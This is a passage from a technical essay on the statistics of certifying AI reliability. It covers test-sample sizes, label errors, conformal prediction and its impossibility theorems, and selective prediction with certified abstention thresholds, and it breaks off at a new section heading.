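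Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing such a rate would require. Software resembles the system with fixed holes, since it is either right or wrong on a given input, but its failures are unpredictable because its inputs are. Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

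Fixing each fault as it appears does not remove the need for long testing. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults tend to take longer to find, and fixing them tends to improve the system less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only further testing can show that it has not.

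Littlewood and Strigini also treat the question as one of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To establish an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a tester therefore needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, unless there was already a strong reason to trust the program. If the tester requires a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, nearly all of the final confidence has to come from sources other than the test.

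In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the best case, where the driverless cars have no deaths, they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. This would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. If the cars do have deaths, but at a rate 20% lower than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so showing that the cars crash no more often than human drivers would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash, which the same fleet could drive in a month.

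The time estimates depend heavily on the size of the fleet. On a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins, whereas Jones's calculation assumes that it has already begun. I think both points stand, and both matter for language models, which can collect millions of real cases within days of release. Those cases can support a certificate for later use, but the users who supply them are using a model that has not yet been certified, and someone still has to check which answers were wrong.

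### Ways to need fewer trials

One way to economise is to test in proportion to real use. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in practice. Dong and colleagues write the overall error rate as

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate there. A region with 0.1% of the traffic adds only 0.01 percentage points to the total even if the system fails on a tenth of its cases, so it needs few trials. This brings the requirement back from 150,000 trials to about 3,000, but only by giving up the promise for each region. People whose requests all come from the rare region still face a 10% error rate.

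The test profile also has to match actual use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in the next. Test sets for machine learning often have the wrong proportions because developers deliberately collect similar numbers of examples of each category. A general-purpose language model has no single profile, since a law firm and a primary school send it different requests.

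Accelerated testing means running trials faster than they would occur in use. It doesn't help with flight-control software, which already receives ten or more inputs a second. But for a system that handles one input a day, Butler and Finelli calculate that a computer running ten tests a second could reach their one-in-a-billion target in 1.3 years. Many uses of language models also involve infrequent inputs, but someone has to judge the answers. If an expert needs five minutes for each, 3,000 answers take 250 hours and 150,000 take about seven years of full-time work.

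Another way to accelerate testing is to sample dangerous cases more often and then correct for the oversampling. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that developers of driverless cars use such methods to encounter rare hazards more often in testing. Oversampling difficult cases saves trials only if errors are concentrated there. The graded system makes 180 of its 200 errors on the hardest tenth of inputs, so a tester who takes half the sample from that tenth, and weights the results accordingly, needs only a third as many trials as simple random sampling to measure the overall error rate equally precisely. With the even system, the same plan would need 64% more trials than simple random sampling.

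Littlewood and Strigini had already identified the problem of scattered errors in ordinary software. If a bridge holds under an excessive load, engineers can infer that it is safe under normal traffic, because more weight means more stress. Software often has no equivalent load to increase, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events.

The remaining option is to bring in evidence from outside the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, do this with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete set of prior probabilities for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less, chiefly a probability θ that the system meets some engineering goal ε. They then find the least favourable set of probabilities that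 fits this belief. For a test without failures, it puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the claimed bound p. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, but the claim to be supported is only that it is as safe as one. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor's initial belief gives no reason to expect anything better.

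The method shows where the confidence comes from, but someone has to justify the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety systems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A language model giving legal advice usually has no such backup. A developer's good record is a weak substitute. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer who succeeded in all ten earlier projects has an expected success rate of 11/12, or about 92%, for the next one, and only if the projects are alike.

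Missing details in failure records can also make an assessor less cautious. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once may conclude that a moderate number of further successes would restore confidence. In one of their scenarios, an assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and allows for both kinds, needs about 1,000 times as many successes. With weaker prior evidence, no number of successes would be enough.

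### Wrong labels set a floor

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise an error. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. If 3.3% of the labels in a test of 2,995 cases were wrong, a perfect model would appear to make about 99 errors.

Let m be the rate at which a model disagrees with the answer key, and l the rate at which the key is wrong. The apparent and true results can differ only on cases where the key is wrong, so the true error rate e satisfies

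e ≤ m + l

Even if a model agrees with the key on a million cases, the test cannot show an error rate below l, because the model may have repeated the key's mistakes. More trials reduce the uncertainty about m but do not reduce l.

Label errors become a bigger problem as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining apparent errors. For the five most accurate vision models in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images that checks had flagged as mislabelled. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Vendrow and colleagues traced about 75% of the apparent errors to faulty questions or labels.

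Wrong labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a benchmark for sorting document pages into categories and estimates that 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet one model scored 98.8%. If the test pages are typical of the whole collection, the model must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 9.3% of them, so its true error rate was at least that high, rather than the apparent 1.2%. One likely reason is that about a third of the test pages have near-copies in the training data, from which a model can learn the same wrong label.

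Checking every case where the model and the key disagree takes fairly little work, because a good model produces few of them. This corrects cases where the key wrongly marks the model's answer as an error, as the cleaned benchmarks did, but it misses cases where both are wrong in the same way. Finding those means rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agree, and the checkers make mistakes too. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, used one listener's judgements of 197 clips as the standard for estimating label accuracy, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a model and its key share a mistake on fewer than 0.1% of cases, a tester would need another 2,995 random checks that find no shared mistakes, made by someone whose own error rate is below 0.1%.

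## Can a statistical guarantee hold in every region, not just on average?

Certifying 50 regions one at a time takes about 50 times as many cases as certifying their average. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, looks like a possible shortcut, because it works with any model and needs fairly few calibration cases. Under this method, a system gives a prediction set, which may contain several answers instead of one. The sets are large enough to achieve a promised coverage, which is the probability that a set contains the right answer.

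### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a language model assigns each customer message to one of 20 departments, and the firm wants 95% coverage. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, needs a calibration set, which in this example contains 999 messages.

The firm first gives each calibration message a score for how badly the model did on it. One common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct department, so a score near 1 means that the model rated the right answer very unlikely. The firm then sorts the 999 scores and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the rank is

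k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the threshold turns out to be 0.93. For a new message, the prediction set contains every department that would score 0.93 or less, which means every department with a model probability of at least 7%. A clear message may get one department and a vague one four.

The proof starts by adding the new message's true score, which nobody knows yet, to the 999 calibration scores. If the 1,000 messages are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the right department only if the new score is above the 950th smallest of the other 999, which requires a rank of 951 or higher. The chance of that is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If no scores are tied, coverage also cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1), so here it lies between 95% and 95.1% (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023, *Conformal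 Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*).

The proof does not depend on the model or on where its errors fall, so the guarantee holds equally for the even system, whose errors are scattered, and the graded one. A worse model needs larger sets to meet the same guarantee.

Scattered errors can make those sets very large. The even system's first answer is right 98% of the time, so one-answer sets are enough for 95% coverage. For 99% coverage, the sets must also include the right answer in half of the cases where the first answer is wrong. If the system is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, it may give the right answer a probability of only 0.2% in those cases. Every set then has to include all answers with a probability of 0.2% or more, because nothing distinguishes these cases from the rest.

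The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. With 999 independent cases, a formula in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, implies that one calibration set in twenty gives true coverage below about 93.8%. Certifying at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence therefore requires a stricter threshold, the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th. It also requires that the cases be drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that is enough for the average. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that the resulting bound closely resembles the one from counting errors on held-out cases.

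### What a 95% average can hide

If a group makes up a share w of the inputs, a method with an overall miss rate of α can have a miss rate of up to α/w in that group. Prediction sets with 95% coverage could miss half the time in a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, and every time in a group that makes up a twentieth.

The group with poor coverage may also be the one that matters most. Gibbs and colleagues describe a model that predicts how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target. Its prediction sets could have the promised coverage on average across all compounds but be far too narrow for the most promising ones, which a laboratory would go on to test.

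The same thing can happen to inputs the system selects itself. Suppose a firm acts only on sets with a single answer and passes the rest to staff. Half the messages get a single-answer set. If all of the 5% of misses fall in that half, 10% of the answers the firm acts on will be wrong. To control that rate, the firm needs a threshold designed for deciding when to abstain.

### Why no method can promise it for every input

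The ideal would be 95% coverage at each input x, for every possible distribution of the data:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.95

Here Y is the right answer and C(X) is the prediction set. Vovk, adapting a result of Lei and Wasserman, proved that only useless sets can meet this guarantee, unless the input x has a positive probability of occurring again. When the answer is a number, such a set has infinite length at least 95% of the time.

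Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that works for any kind of answer. It takes an input x that has zero probability of occurring in the real world, and any answer y, however absurd. It then compares the real world with a second one in which each case has a tiny probability ε of being replaced by x with the right answer y. In the second world the right answer to x is always y, so a method whose 95% guarantee holds at x must include y in its set for x at least 95% of the time. The method builds that set from n calibration cases, which are the same in both worlds with a probability of at least 1 − nε. In the real world, it must therefore include y at least 95% − nε of the time. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the method must include every possible answer y at least 95% of the time.

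With 20 departments, the average set must then contain at least 19 of them. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that one could do as well without a model by returning all the answers 95% of the time and none the other 5%. The sets are useless even when the real data are well behaved, because the method has to guard against other possibilities that it cannot rule out.

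For a system that either gives one answer or declines, the theorem turns into a limit on the answer rate. Declining corresponds to a set of all the answers. Take any two possible answers to x. Whatever the system replies differs from at least one of them, and by the same argument it can differ from each at most 5% of the time. It can therefore answer at most 10% of the time. The limit is harsher still if the 5% applies only to the answers the system actually gives, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's definition of the error rate. If q is the probability that the system answers x, then

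q ≤ 2 × 0.05 × q

which is possible only if q is zero. A system that promised an error rate below 50% on every single input, with no assumptions about the data, could never answer at all.

Switching to a different statistical method does not avoid the problem, because the proof applies to any procedure. Tibshirani and colleagues also show that any method that guarantees marginal (average) coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction.

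### Covering every group above a certain size

Most users could accept a weaker guarantee than 95% coverage for every input. A method might instead guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the inputs, however the group is defined. Barber and colleagues show that this is easy to achieve with wider prediction sets, and that no method can achieve it with much narrower ones.

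The easy way is to ask for 99.5% coverage overall. Let α be the miss rate allowed in each group and δ the smallest group size, and suppose the method misses at most αδ of all cases. For any group G with a share of at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in G) = P(in G) × P(miss | in G) ≥ δ × P(miss | in G)

Dividing by δ gives P(miss | in G) ≤ α. For example, if α is 5% and δ is 10%, the overall miss rate is at most αδ, or 0.5%. Even if every miss fell in one group containing a tenth of the inputs, the miss rate in that group would be at most 5%.

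This solution is crude because it enlarges the sets everywhere, even for groups that may not need it. But the main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that when inputs are continuous, so that no exact input ever recurs, no method can do much better by finding the groups with poor coverage and enlarging the sets only for them. On average, the sets must still be at least 95% as large as the smallest sets that would give 99.5% coverage if the true distribution were known. The bound is 95% rather than 100% because a method could occasionally return an empty set at random, which lowers the average size but serves no useful purpose.

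The reason is that "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are all drawn from an enormous list of cases from the real distribution. If the list is long enough, drawing from it is practically indistinguishable from ordinary sampling. Each input appears on the list only once, with one right answer, so one can mark the tenth of the cases that the method is most likely to miss and define those inputs as a group. The group makes up 10% of the list, so the promise applies to it, and the method must cover 95% of the cases it handles worst. Apart from the trick with empty sets, that leaves room for misses on only 5% of 10% of the cases, or 0.5%.

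How much this widens the intervals depends on the errors. If a model predicts a number and its errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81, so the intervals become 43% wider. To protect groups as small as 1%, the intervals would need 99.95% coverage and would be 78% wider than at 95%, which many users could accept.

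Suppose the graded and even systems, which each make 200 errors on 10,000 inputs, can enlarge a set only by declining to answer, and that they decline the hardest inputs first. A declined input counts as covered, because a set of all the answers contains the right one. To reach 99.5% coverage, a system can make at most 50 errors. The graded system gets down to 20 by declining the hardest 1,000 inputs, and still answers 90% of them all. The even system has to decline 7,500 inputs to get down to 50 errors, so it answers only 25%, and 2% of those answers are still wrong. Its coverage rises only because it answers fewer inputs, so a coverage figure alone does not give the error rate inside an envelope.

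### Is text an exception?

These theorems assume that no exact input recurs, which is true of measurements with endless decimals but not of text. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited input length can receive only finitely many different prompts, and some, such as "hello", are very common.

The exception applies to common prompts. Vovk notes that if an input has a positive probability, a method can ignore all other calibration cases and use only the copies of that input. By the rank formula, 95% coverage requires at least 19 copies, and 99% requires at least 99. With fewer, the rank is higher than the number of scores, and the set has to contain every answer. A firm whose software sends the same request every morning could get a guarantee for that request, but after checking the answer 19 times, it might store the answer instead of requesting it again.

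Most prompts do not recur like this. Suppose a prompt makes up one in a million requests, and the calibration set has 1,000 cases. There is at least a 99.9% chance that the set does not contain the prompt, in which case the set would be the same if the prompt had a different right answer. By the earlier argument, a method with 95% coverage on every prompt must then include each possible answer to this one at least 94.9% of the time. The finite number of possible prompts lowers the figure by 0.1 percentage points.

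The theorem about groups also holds in a similar way. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that if m cases are drawn from a list of M equally likely ones, the chance of drawing any case twice is at most m(m − 1)/(2M). For 1,000 cases from a list of a billion, that is about 0.05%, so the calibration set would almost always have no repeats, like a sample of continuous inputs.

Whether such a guarantee is feasible therefore depends on how many different inputs make up most of the traffic, not on how many are possible. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) calls this number the effective support size. A form with ten questions and five options for each has almost 10 million possible combinations, but if people nearly always fill it in the same few hundred ways, a guarantee for each of those is feasible. Open-ended conversation has a very large effective support size, because almost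 every long message is new.

### Groups fixed in advance

The impossibility results concern guarantees for groups that nobody has specified. A guarantee is easy to give for each group if someone lists the groups before looking at the calibration data. The firm from the earlier example could divide its messages by language, or by whether they include a picture, and run the procedure separately for each group, using that group's own scores and threshold. Cases within a group are exchangeable, so the ranking argument applies unchanged. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's grids of rectangles.

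The groups can even depend on the correct answer, although nobody knows it when the method makes its prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, for each possible answer, the method compares its score only with the scores of calibration cases for which that answer was correct, and includes the answer if its score is low enough. In a spam filter, this gives separate guarantees for spam and for legitimate mail. Vovk points out that people usually want this, because losing a real email does more harm than letting an advertisement through.

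As with separate tests, each group needs its own calibration cases, at least 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. At that minimum, a single unlucky case can set the threshold. Even with 99 cases in a group and a 95% target, one calibration set in twenty gives true coverage below about 91%. A group with too few cases gets prediction sets that contain every possible answer, which is safe but not useful.

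Separate groups also cannot overlap, although a person may be a young man, a smoker and a diabetic at once. Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by computing a threshold for each group and giving every input the highest threshold among its groups. This is valid for any collection of groups, but Gibbs and colleagues object that the calculation can be infeasible and that the prediction sets can be much larger than necessary.

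### Limiting the complexity of the groups

A patient needs a guarantee for people similar to them, not for every conceivable group. One way to express this is to describe each patient by d numbers, such as age and blood pressure, and require 95% coverage in every ball that contains at least 10% of patients. A ball here means all patients within some distance of a given point. There are infinitely many balls, but the impossibility proof requires groups that can pick out an arbitrary tenth of patients, and balls are too simple in shape to do that.

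The standard measure of this kind of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a family of groups, it is the size of the largest set of points such that, for every subset, some group contains the points in that subset and none of the others in the set. Discs on a flat surface have VC dimension 3, and balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

Barber and colleagues prove that if the family's VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases, and almost all sets of points can be divided in this way, then guaranteeing coverage in every group of the family is no easier than guaranteeing it in every possible group. (They prove this for a slightly stronger guarantee, which must hold for all exchangeable data.) They also prove that if the dimension is far below δn/log²(n), their method produces intervals close to the best that could be built in the same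 way with full knowledge of the distribution.

For 10,000 calibration cases and groups of at least 10%, δn/log²(n) is about 12. Leaving aside an unspecified constant, this suggests that balls are practical for patients described by a handful of measurements. Text is much harder, because language models typically represent a passage by a thousand numbers or more. With a thousand numbers and fewer than 500 labelled cases, the guarantee is no better than the crude solution, and δn/log²(n) reaches the VC dimension only at about two million cases. The theorems leave open how well a method could do between 500 and two million cases.

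### From groups to weights

Gibbs and colleagues put all of these promises on one scale. They start from the fact that exact 95% coverage at every input is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.95)] = 0 for every function f

The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and f gives each input a weight. The equation means that average coverage with these weights is 95%. Requiring this for every f is impossible, but one can require it for a chosen class of functions. If f can only be constant, this gives the ordinary marginal guarantee. If f can be any combination of "in this group" indicators, it gives a guarantee for each group, even if the groups overlap.

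To achieve this, the method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the input. The threshold is fitted by quantile regression, which is like ordinary curve fitting except that the curve is meant to lie above 95% of the scores instead of running through the middle. When the fit is as good as possible, raising or lowering the curve slightly over any one group would not improve it. This requires about 5% of the scores in every group to be above the curve.

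The fit must include the new case, because the ranking argument relies on treating it exactly like the others. Its score is unknown, so the method fills in the score of each candidate answer. An earlier method left out the new case, and in simulations its coverage fell noticeably below the target when the number of adjustable weights was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases.

With a collection of groups 𝒢, coverage in each group G is at least 95%, and if the scores vary continuously, it exceeds 95% by at most

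|𝒢| / ((n + 1) × P(X in G))

where |𝒢| is the number of groups. For 50 overlapping groups that each contain 10% of the inputs, this excess is at most 0.5 percentage points with 99,999 calibration cases and 5 points with 9,999. With fewer cases than that, the bound no longer rules out sets that contain everything. Once there are as many adjustable weights as cases in the fit, including the new one, the curve can pass through every score and the sets do contain everything.

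For richer classes, such as all smooth weightings of the inputs, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the curve from bending too much. Exact coverage is then impossible, but the method can estimate how far coverage will fall short under any particular weighting. A weighting can also represent a change in the mix of inputs, so these results give some protection when the cases in use differ from the calibration cases in a foreseen way.

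Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, extend the approach to groups that depend on the right answer and to partial membership, which is useful when, for example, nobody recorded people's ethnicity and one can only estimate it. They also show that the error in coverage falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the average number of calibration cases per group, and that no method can improve on that rate. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many cases.

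Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, relax the guarantee in another way. They limit an average that gives extra weight to high miss rates, such as the root mean square, rather than limiting the miss rate in every neighbourhood of the input space. If the overall miss rate is 5%, up to 10% of neighbourhoods could have a miss rate of 50% or more. If the root mean square is 5%, at most 1% of them could, because 0.05²/0.5² is 0.01. This protects against neglected regions better than limiting an ordinary average does, but it does not identify the neighbourhoods with high miss rates.

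### Why smoothness matters

All these guarantees are averages over some region or weighting. An average is informative about a particular input only if the inputs around it behave similarly. The spike in the impossibility proof is the extreme case in which they do not, because x has a completely different answer from the normal inputs around it. Barber and colleagues cite a large body of work that avoids the impossibility by assuming that no such spikes exist. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly between inputs, methods that learn from smaller and smaller neighbourhoods approach 95% coverage at each input as the data grow.

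Stronger assumptions can give an exact guarantee with little data. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for fitting a straight line has the stated coverage at every input, provided that the true relationship is a straight line and the noise is normal and equally large everywhere. Each observation then provides information about every input, even distant ones.

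If the error rate changes smoothly with difficulty, a certificate for the average error rate in a band also limits the rate at each input in it. Suppose inputs lie on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, and the error rate changes by at most 1 percentage point over any tenth of the scale. If a tester divides the scale into ten equal bands, the error rate at any input is within 1 point of its band's average. Certifying that the average in a band is below 2% therefore also certifies that the rate at every input in that band is below 3%. Narrower bands would reduce the 1-point margin, but each would need its own calibration cases.

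The number of regions grows quickly when the error rate depends on more than one feature. Six features with ten bands each make a million regions, and 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases in each, or 19 million in total. Smoothness is therefore most useful when the error rate depends on only a few features.

Scattered errors are a problem for this approach because an input's error rate can differ sharply from that of its neighbours. This happens when a model fails on particular prompts every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on some prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. It does not happen when every input has the same 2% chance of error, because the error rate is then uniform. A tester could still certify an average error rate of 2% for a category that includes prompts the model always fails, but could not turn that average into a rate for any one prompt.

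Calibration data also cannot establish that there are no holes. If one request in a million would hit a hole, a thousand cases will almost certainly miss it, and the data will look the same as if the hole did not exist. Testing near-copies can show that a model's errors are not smooth, but claiming that they are smooth requires a reason from outside the data, such as an understanding of how the system produces its answers.

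Smoothness also depends on which inputs count as neighbours. Errors on pictures of overlapping objects look scattered when the pictures are sorted by difficulty, but not when they are sorted by overlap. A language model's errors might likewise follow some feature that nobody has measured. The model's confidence is an obvious candidate for such a feature, since it is available for every input and reduces thousands of dimensions to one. Sorting inputs by confidence would make regional guarantees far easier to obtain, provided that the model is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong.

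## Can a model mark out its own envelope by declining to answer?

Selective prediction turns a score such as confidence into an operating envelope. The system gives each input x a score κ(x), which estimates how reliable its answer is, and someone picks a threshold θ. The selection function is then

g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The envelope is the set of inputs the model answers rather than declines. Nobody has to describe this set in words, and its inputs may share no feature that a person could see. The envelope could therefore exclude inputs the model would get wrong, even if they look scattered when sorted by difficulty.

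The score does not have to be a true probability, because only the order of the inputs matters. A threshold can work if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on this when they use "softmax response", the largest of the numbers a classifier assigns to its possible answers. These numbers add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but critics have objected to treating them that way.

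### Trading answers for accuracy

Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually lowers the error rate too. Plotting error rate against answer rate shows the trade-offs the system can offer. If we knew each input's true chance of error, the best rule would be to decline the inputs with the highest chance first, since that removes the most errors for each answer given up. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits this rule to a line of work that includes C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. In practice nobody knows these chances, so the system has to use the score instead.

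*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces the modern form of the curve to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener. It also describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. One sets the error rate and has the model answer as many inputs as possible, and the other sets the share of inputs the model answers and minimizes errors. A certificate needs the first method because it guarantees an error rate.

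Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017. They compared softmax response with a second score, calculated by switching off random parts of the network several times and measuring how much the output varies. When the ImageNet classifier answered 60% of inputs, with one guess per input, the error rate was 10% using softmax response and more than 20% using the second score. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the choice of score.

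Their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, show how well a good confidence score can work. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures. With a threshold that guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% on the pictures it answered, it still answered 79% of the test set. Declining the other 21% removed roughly 89% of the errors, so most errors were on pictures where the network had low confidence.

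### Certifying a threshold with Learn then Test

Choosing a threshold directly from the curve is unsafe because, if a tester tries many thresholds on the same cases, the one that looks best will do so partly by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test.

Suppose a firm has 3,000 labelled cases. It wants an error rate of at most 2%, and accepts a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong. It first lists some candidate thresholds. For each one, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the true error rate among the answers is above 2%. It counts the cases that pass the threshold and the errors among them, then calculates the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly 2%. This probability, the p-value, comes from the same binomial sum as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

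| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 24 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.80 | 2,400 | 44 | 1.8% | 31% |

The firm starts with the strictest threshold and moves down the list while the p-value is at most 5%. It stops at the first failure, 0.80, and uses the lowest threshold that passed, 0.90. The system then answers 60% of inputs. At 0.80 the observed error rate was also below 2%, but a system with a true rate of 2% would produce so few errors about a third of the time.

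Because the firm tests the thresholds in order, the four tests at 5% each carry a total risk of at most 5%, not 20%. The firm can certify an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above 2%, only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The argument requires the firm to fix the order before it looks at the calibration results. It does not require the error rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises, and it works for any model and any score.

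The simplest alternative is to divide the 5% among all the thresholds, but this makes each test needlessly strict when there are a thousand of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches by repeatedly halving the list of thresholds and divides the 5% among the steps of the search. With 5,000 calibration cases there are 13 steps, so each test has to meet a standard 13 times as strict as a single test would.

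Testing the strictest threshold first can end the search before any threshold is approved. If only 100 cases pass that threshold, the test fails even if none of them contains an error, because a 2% target at 95% confidence requires 149 error-free cases. Testers therefore leave out thresholds that too few cases pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that starts from several points on the list and splits the allowed chance of a false pass among them.

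Only answered cases count towards a certificate, so a system that answers half its inputs needs about 6,000 labelled cases to get the 2,995 error-free answers required for a 0.1% target. The certified error rate is again an average over all answers that pass the threshold, so the envelope can still contain a kind of question on which the system is confident and usually wrong.

### The least a system must decline

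However well a tester chooses the threshold, there is a minimum amount of abstention. Let μ be the error rate before any abstention, α the target and p the answer rate. The errors among the answered inputs can make up at most αp of all inputs. The errors among the declined inputs can make up at most 1 − p, which happens if every declined answer would have been wrong. Together they have to account for all the errors:

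μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the abstention floor:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte gives the example of a language model with 72 billion parameters that finds names in news text and is wrong 24% of the time. To bring the error rate among its answers down to 10%, it must decline at least 0.14 / 0.9, or 15.6%, of inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would get 240 wrong. If it declined 156 of those and answered everything else, it would make 84 errors in 844 answers, which is just under 10%. A model with 3 billion parameters is wrong 42% of the time on the same task and must decline at least 35.6% of inputs. More calibration data cannot lower these minimums.

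To reach the floor, a system has to decline only inputs it would get wrong, which takes a perfect confidence score. With real scores, the system also declines many inputs it would get right. The table applies the formula to Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on CIFAR-10.

| Guaranteed error rate | Declined in the test | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| 3% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
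| 5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

Even with this good score, the model declined about three to four times as many pictures as it would have with a perfect one. Part of the gap is the safety margin that any finite calibration set requires, but most of it comes from pictures the model got right with low confidence.

At the other extreme is a score that has nothing to do with the errors. The share of errors among the answered inputs is then the same as among all inputs, at every threshold:

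R = μ × P(answered) / P(answered) = μ

If μ is above the target, the only threshold that meets the target is one that declines every input. The even system, with its 2% error rate, is in this position if it uses difficulty as its score. With a perfect score, the same system could meet a target of 0.1% by declining only 1.9% of inputs. For a model that is already good, the floor is therefore a minor obstacle, and what the model can offer depends almost entirely on how well the score separates its few errors from its correct answers.

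### How good the score has to be

Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

A simple model converts these numbers into answer rates. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The closer the curves are, the lower the AUROC. Suppose also that a system errs on 2% of inputs and must reduce this to 0.5%.

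| AUROC | Share of inputs the system can answer |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02% |
| 0.70 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 32% |
| 0.80 | 52% |
| 0.84 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 83% |
| 1.00 | 98.5% |

Small differences in AUROC matter a great deal here. A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.6 is clearly better than chance but leaves practically no envelope. Real confidence scores do not follow neat bell curves, and two scores with the same AUROC can behave differently among the most confident answers, which make up a strict envelope. A few errors made with top confidence barely change the AUROC but can make a low error target unreachable.

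### 716 attempts to certify a threshold

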